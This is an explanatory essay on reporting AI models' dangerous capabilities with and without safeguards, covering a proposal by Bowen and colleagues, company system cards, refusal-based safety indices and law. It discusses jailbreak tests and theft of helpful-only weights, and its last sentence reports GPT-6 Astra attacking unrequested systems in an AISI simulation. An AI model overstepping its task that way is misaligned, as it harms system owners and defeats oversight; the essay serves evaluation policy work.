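Some organisations try to show the public what AI models will do. CivAI's *How Far Will AI Go?* is an interactive web page where visitors pick a topic, an AI model and a language, and the model writes instructions. CivAI wants policymakers, teachers and the public to know what current systems will help people do.

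CivAI chose topics that are unethical but not seriously dangerous or illegal, such as how to hide an affair with a coworker. This makes the page safe to publish but limits what a visitor can learn from it. Most adults could think of ways to hide an affair without help, so the demonstration shows that a public model will help with something wrong, but not that it can do something dangerous. The visitor has to imagine a similarly fluent, step-by-step answer on a subject such as explosives and assume that it would be just as good.

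That assumption is often wrong, as the biology trials and the jailbreak experiments showed. The demonstration also uses answers that publicly available models already give. It may surprise people who thought assistants refuse everything unpleasant, but it doesn't show them the capabilities that refusals hide.

To make up for this, the page describes real cases. An army veteran who bombed a Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked an AI system about quantities of explosives and where to buy supplies. A 16-year-old consulted one while planning a knife attack in Israel that March. These cases show that people with violent plans do ask assistants for help and sometimes get it, but not whether the attackers learned anything they couldn't have found with a search engine. The third item, a warning about biological weapons by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, describes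 something that hasn't happened.

CivAI also illustrates how wider access could increase the danger. In its figures, 30,000 people could carry out a certain kind of dangerous activity in 2022, 200,000 can in 2026, and 1.5 million will be able to in 2028. It assumes that a constant 0.001% of them would do it, which gives roughly zero, two and fifteen people. The increase comes entirely from the assumed growth in the number of people able to do it. The biology trials suggest that this growth is slower for laboratory work than for computer tasks, and a single curve for all dangerous activities doesn't show that difference.

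CivAI gives no evidence of how the demonstration affects visitors' opinions. It could find out fairly easily by asking visitors how dangerous they think AI is, with a random half answering before they press the button and the other half afterwards. Also asking both groups how capable they think the model is would show whether visitors had learned about its abilities or had only become more worried.

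## The proposal to report results with and without safeguards

Most people learn about a model's hidden abilities from reports published by the company that hides them. In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues proposed that AI companies test every frontier model twice and report both results. A pre-mitigation evaluation measures what dangerous things the model can do without safeguards, and a post-mitigation evaluation measures how often it helps with dangerous requests once the safeguards are on.

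Companies would at least have to announce whether a model had crossed set thresholds of dangerous capability, though the public wouldn't necessarily see every score. They would give the details to government bodies such as AISI, which would write public summaries and could also run their own tests on the version without safeguards.

### Why one result is not enough

Together, the two results put a model in one of four groups.

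| Dangerous capability | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | May be safe to release, but a stronger successor will need better safeguards | Probably safe to release, even as an open-weight model |
| High | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve | May be safe as an online product if the company protects the weights |

If a company reports only that its model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, readers can't tell how much harm a jailbreak or a theft could do. Either would do little harm if the model's capability is low, but could be a disaster if it is high. A high virology score alone doesn't show whether any subscriber could use the model's knowledge.

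Bowen and colleagues think companies should measure refusals even in a model that can't do much harm, since the result shows whether the companies' methods are likely to work on a more dangerous model later.

### A trial run with four models

The team tried this on OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability from the public models' answers to the roughly 400 chemistry questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which the models almost never refused. To test the safeguards, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as dangerous requests and kept the 39 that a separate filter classified as unsafe.

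| Model | Accuracy on chemistry | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 is similar to GPT-4o in accuracy but to Claude and Gemini in the share of requests answered, so a reader who saw only one of these measures would miss one of the similarities.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, set the limits at 60% accuracy and 20% compliance. By these limits, o1 and GPT-4o both have high capability, but o1 has strong safeguards and GPT-4o has weak ones. The researchers say the limits are arbitrary. If the accuracy limit were 80%, all four models would count as low in capability, and GPT-4o would go from unsafe to possibly safe.

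The refusal test was also small, with only 39 requests. The three more cautious models each answered four to six of them (10–15%), which is too few to rank those models. GPT-4o wrote the requests and may have worded them in ways that made it more likely to answer.

### What companies reported in early 2025

Bowen and colleagues checked what the leading companies had disclosed and found detailed results both with and without safeguards only in OpenAI's system card for o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but it didn't say how often those versions still refused and gave no results with safeguards. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. It said the model refused more often than earlier ones but gave no rate.

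Meta publicly reported its chemical and biological tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, stating that it had found no meaningful uplift. Readers couldn't tell which version Meta had tested. In its cyber tests, Meta described some models as having no guardrails, but they still refused requests. Alibaba published only a basic refusal test for Qwen-2, and DeepSeek published no safety tests for DeepSeek-V3.

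Outside evaluators mostly tested the public versions, possibly because companies gave them nothing else. That has changed somewhat, because AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers off.

### What they report now

Anthropic now names the version it tested. The cyber results it published in June 2026 were for Mythos 5, and those in its September system card were for Mythos 5.1. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on that system card, indicates that the biology assessment was also of Mythos 5.1. It adds that reviewers agreed the model wasn't a world-leading expert, and most thought it could do most steps of the work but left narrow gaps.

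Anthropic's readers therefore learn a good deal about the restricted version but less about the public one, Fable 5, because Anthropic published no separate cyber scores for it. Any such score would depend on how the tester counted blocks and fallbacks.

Anthropic did report results with and without safeguards for one test of Claude Opus 5, which measured whether the model could run an influence operation, a coordinated campaign to manipulate people, without human help. According to the company, the helpful-only version was well below the level needed, and the finished model refused. Opus 5 therefore belongs in the group with low capability and strong safeguards, at least for this risk. Readers could not have judged its capability from the refusals alone.

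OpenAI's cyber results for Astra come closest to the proposal, because readers can compare the completion rates by default and with Daybreak Blue. But Daybreak Blue keeps the refusal training, so neither rate is fully without safeguards.

According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also states that Astra's highest cyber scores come from tests without the production safeguards. On the version of ExploitBench with newer flaws, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, but ordinary customers shouldn't expect either result.

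People can easily lose labels like these when they copy the scores. In a table of ExploitGym results, noze lists 30.4% for Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for Opus 5. Fable 5.1's safeguards block exploit development, so the 30.4% is probably Mythos 5.1's score. A subscriber who read the table would expect Fable to do work that its safeguards block.

Google relies more on thresholds. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels by the risk a model would pose "absent mitigation measures", so they concern underlying capability. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the framework to that model and covers risks including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that Google found this later model had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level.

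This is roughly the minimum that Bowen and colleagues asked for. Readers learn whether the model has crossed a threshold, but not how much its safeguards hide. The definition of the critical level implies that Google should test the model without safeguards, but a statement that the model falls below that level doesn't show whether Google did so.

### Grok 4.6, with and without safeguards

xAI, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, explains most explicitly why it matters which version of a model is tested. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) says that the company tests capability without production safeguards because they would "mask the model's full capability". The company measures refusals separately.

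| Subject | Ability without safeguards | Response with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Reproduced 79.7% of known flaws on CyberGym | Complied with 6.9% of harmful or dual-use requests |
| Biology | 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test | Refused 100% of dangerous biology queries |

Readers can see that Grok has much more knowledge than users can get from it, but they can't subtract one column from the other because the columns report different tests. SpaceXAI would have to rerun CyberGym with the cyber safeguards on to measure how much they hide.

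It is also unclear whether one biology test was run with safeguards. Grok refused 90.7% of the most sensitive queries in an internal set of dual-use questions. SpaceXAI says it ran its biology tests without production safeguards unless it states otherwise, and it doesn't state otherwise here. Either this test was an unmarked exception, or Grok refused most of these questions even without the safeguards. If Grok does refuse without them, some of its other biology scores might understate what it can do.

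The 6.9% comes from SpaceXAI's own test. SpaceXAI reports that Claude Opus 4.8 complied with 22.8% of such requests on that test and GPT-5.6 Sol with 35.7%. Some dual-use requests are legitimate, though, so a lower rate isn't always better for users. SpaceXAI corrected its results on this test five days after publishing the card.

SpaceXAI also gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6, and says the evaluators confirmed the company's cyber findings. It promises never to weaken the model silently or fall back to another one. Anthropic could not have made that promise about Fable 5 in June. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 in September, and *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) calls the model's safeguards the company's best calibrated so far.

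### What outsiders can check

Some organisations now review the documents themselves. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card's transparency and verifiability with those of earlier Anthropic cards and of cards from OpenAI and Google. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what companies test and how well they explain their methods.

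These reviews can reveal that a result is missing, but outsiders need access to the model to check whether a published result is right. The Chinese developer Z.ai said in a survey that it has given outside evaluators a helpful-only or base model through an API with no limit on queries, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). This access would be unusually generous, but the claim is self-reported, and anyone can already download the company's open-weight models.

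### A safety score that measures refusals

A model can also get a high safety score from a test that doesn't measure what it could do without safeguards. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one such score, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, on 1 December. The company, which compares AI models, wants to help people choose a model by showing how reliably each one refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

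The index combines five evaluations. One is based on Scale AI's *Fortress*, a set of more than 1,010 expert-written prompts, each paired with a harmless counterpart. Scale AI distinguishes *Fortress* from the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures what a model knows rather than how well its safeguards work. Another evaluation in the index tests whether models still refuse when users try common jailbreaks.

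The final score is an average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Including harmless requests prevents a model that refuses everything from coming first. But if two models both refuse 95% of harmful requests and answer 95% of harmless ones, both score 95 whatever the weights, even if one could write a working browser exploit and the other couldn't write a simple program. The index therefore helps a reader choose a model's column in the table of four groups, but not its row.

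Artificial Analysis also plots the scores against its general Intelligence Index. This gives a rough idea of how much capability refusals hide, since reliable refusals probably hide more in a highly capable model than in a weak one. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index in November with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But a general score doesn't measure how good a model is at virology or hacking.

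The index tests closed models through the developer's own service and runs open-weight models locally without separate safety classifiers. This matches what a determined user could access, but a closed model's score may partly reflect filters outside the model.

Artificial Analysis presents the index as a starting point and limits it to harms that almost everyone condemns. The index does what it sets out to do, but someone who sees only its name could think a high score means the model has no dangerous abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a similar name but grades companies rather than models, which could add to the confusion.

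On the same day, Gray Swan (2026) announced a Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 benchmarks, including tests of safeguards and of abilities that could contribute to chemical or biological harm. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and publishes the results, though it also does private evaluations for AI companies. If it can access only the public version of a closed model, its capability scores will be too low wherever safeguards interfere with the tests.

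### What the law asks for

Bowen and colleagues also looked at whether laws would require companies to report both results. The European Union's AI Act itself doesn't, but it leaves many of the details to a Code of Practice. The Code's second draft came very close to the proposal. It asked companies to compare a model's risk with and without safety measures, and to test separately what the model can do and what it tends to do. Bowen and colleagues warned that later drafts might change this, so the second draft isn't a reliable guide to what companies must do now.

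Article 92 of the Act lets authorities run their own evaluations of general-purpose models, including through an API, and get the source code if necessary. A regulator could use this power to check a company's claims. The public would benefit only if the regulator did so and published something about its findings.

Bowen and colleagues examined California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, but it didn't explicitly require results with and without safeguards. A board created by the bill might have asked for them in its guidance. Bowen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could realistically pass such a requirement, but that companies may not have to report both results unless the law explicitly says so.

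### Objections

Publishing what a model can do without safeguards might tell attackers which models are worth stealing or jailbreaking. Bowen and colleagues would address this by sharing sensitive details only between companies and governments. A score gives an attacker little practical help, though. PYMNTS reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, serious flaws in Firefox during testing. That figure shows how skilled the model is without revealing where the flaws are. And if the public learns only that a model has crossed a threshold, people who suspect the announcement is marketing will have little reason to change their minds.

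A more serious worry is that a company may have to build a helpful-only model for these tests, and someone could steal it. Bowen and colleagues recommend strong security and restricted access, which reduce the risk but don't remove it. Outside testers can work through an API, so they don't need a copy of the weights. The added risk depends on where the safeguards are. Fable 5's classifiers are separate from its main weights, so a thief who took those weights would bypass the classifiers anyway, but would still face the refusal training, which a helpful-only model doesn't have.

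Tests without safeguards may also make a model look more dangerous than it is in practice. Most attackers can't get a model without safeguards, high scores don't mean that a beginner could do the work in a laboratory, and graders sometimes mistake a useless answer for a dangerous one. Adding a result with safeguards helps with the first problem, because it shows what a subscriber can get. It doesn't help with the other two, since both results could come from the same unrealistic test. Trials with people would be better evidence, but they are slow and expensive.

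Bowen and colleagues worry more about the opposite error, underestimating what a model can do, because a capability score is only a lower bound. They suggest leaving a margin for capabilities the test missed.

One good argument that a model is safe may be enough to justify releasing it. The company could argue either that the model can't do anything dangerous even when it doesn't refuse, or that its safeguards are reliable enough that its hidden abilities don't matter. Some people think a company needs nothing more, but Bowen and colleagues reply that the tests should also help companies and governments plan for safeguards that fail and for stronger models to come.

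The proposal also leaves out what a model does without being asked, and Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that they designed it mainly to address misuse. A customer could know how well GPT-6 Astra writes exploits with and without its safeguards and still not know that it might attack systems nobody asked it to attack, as it did in AISI's simulation.
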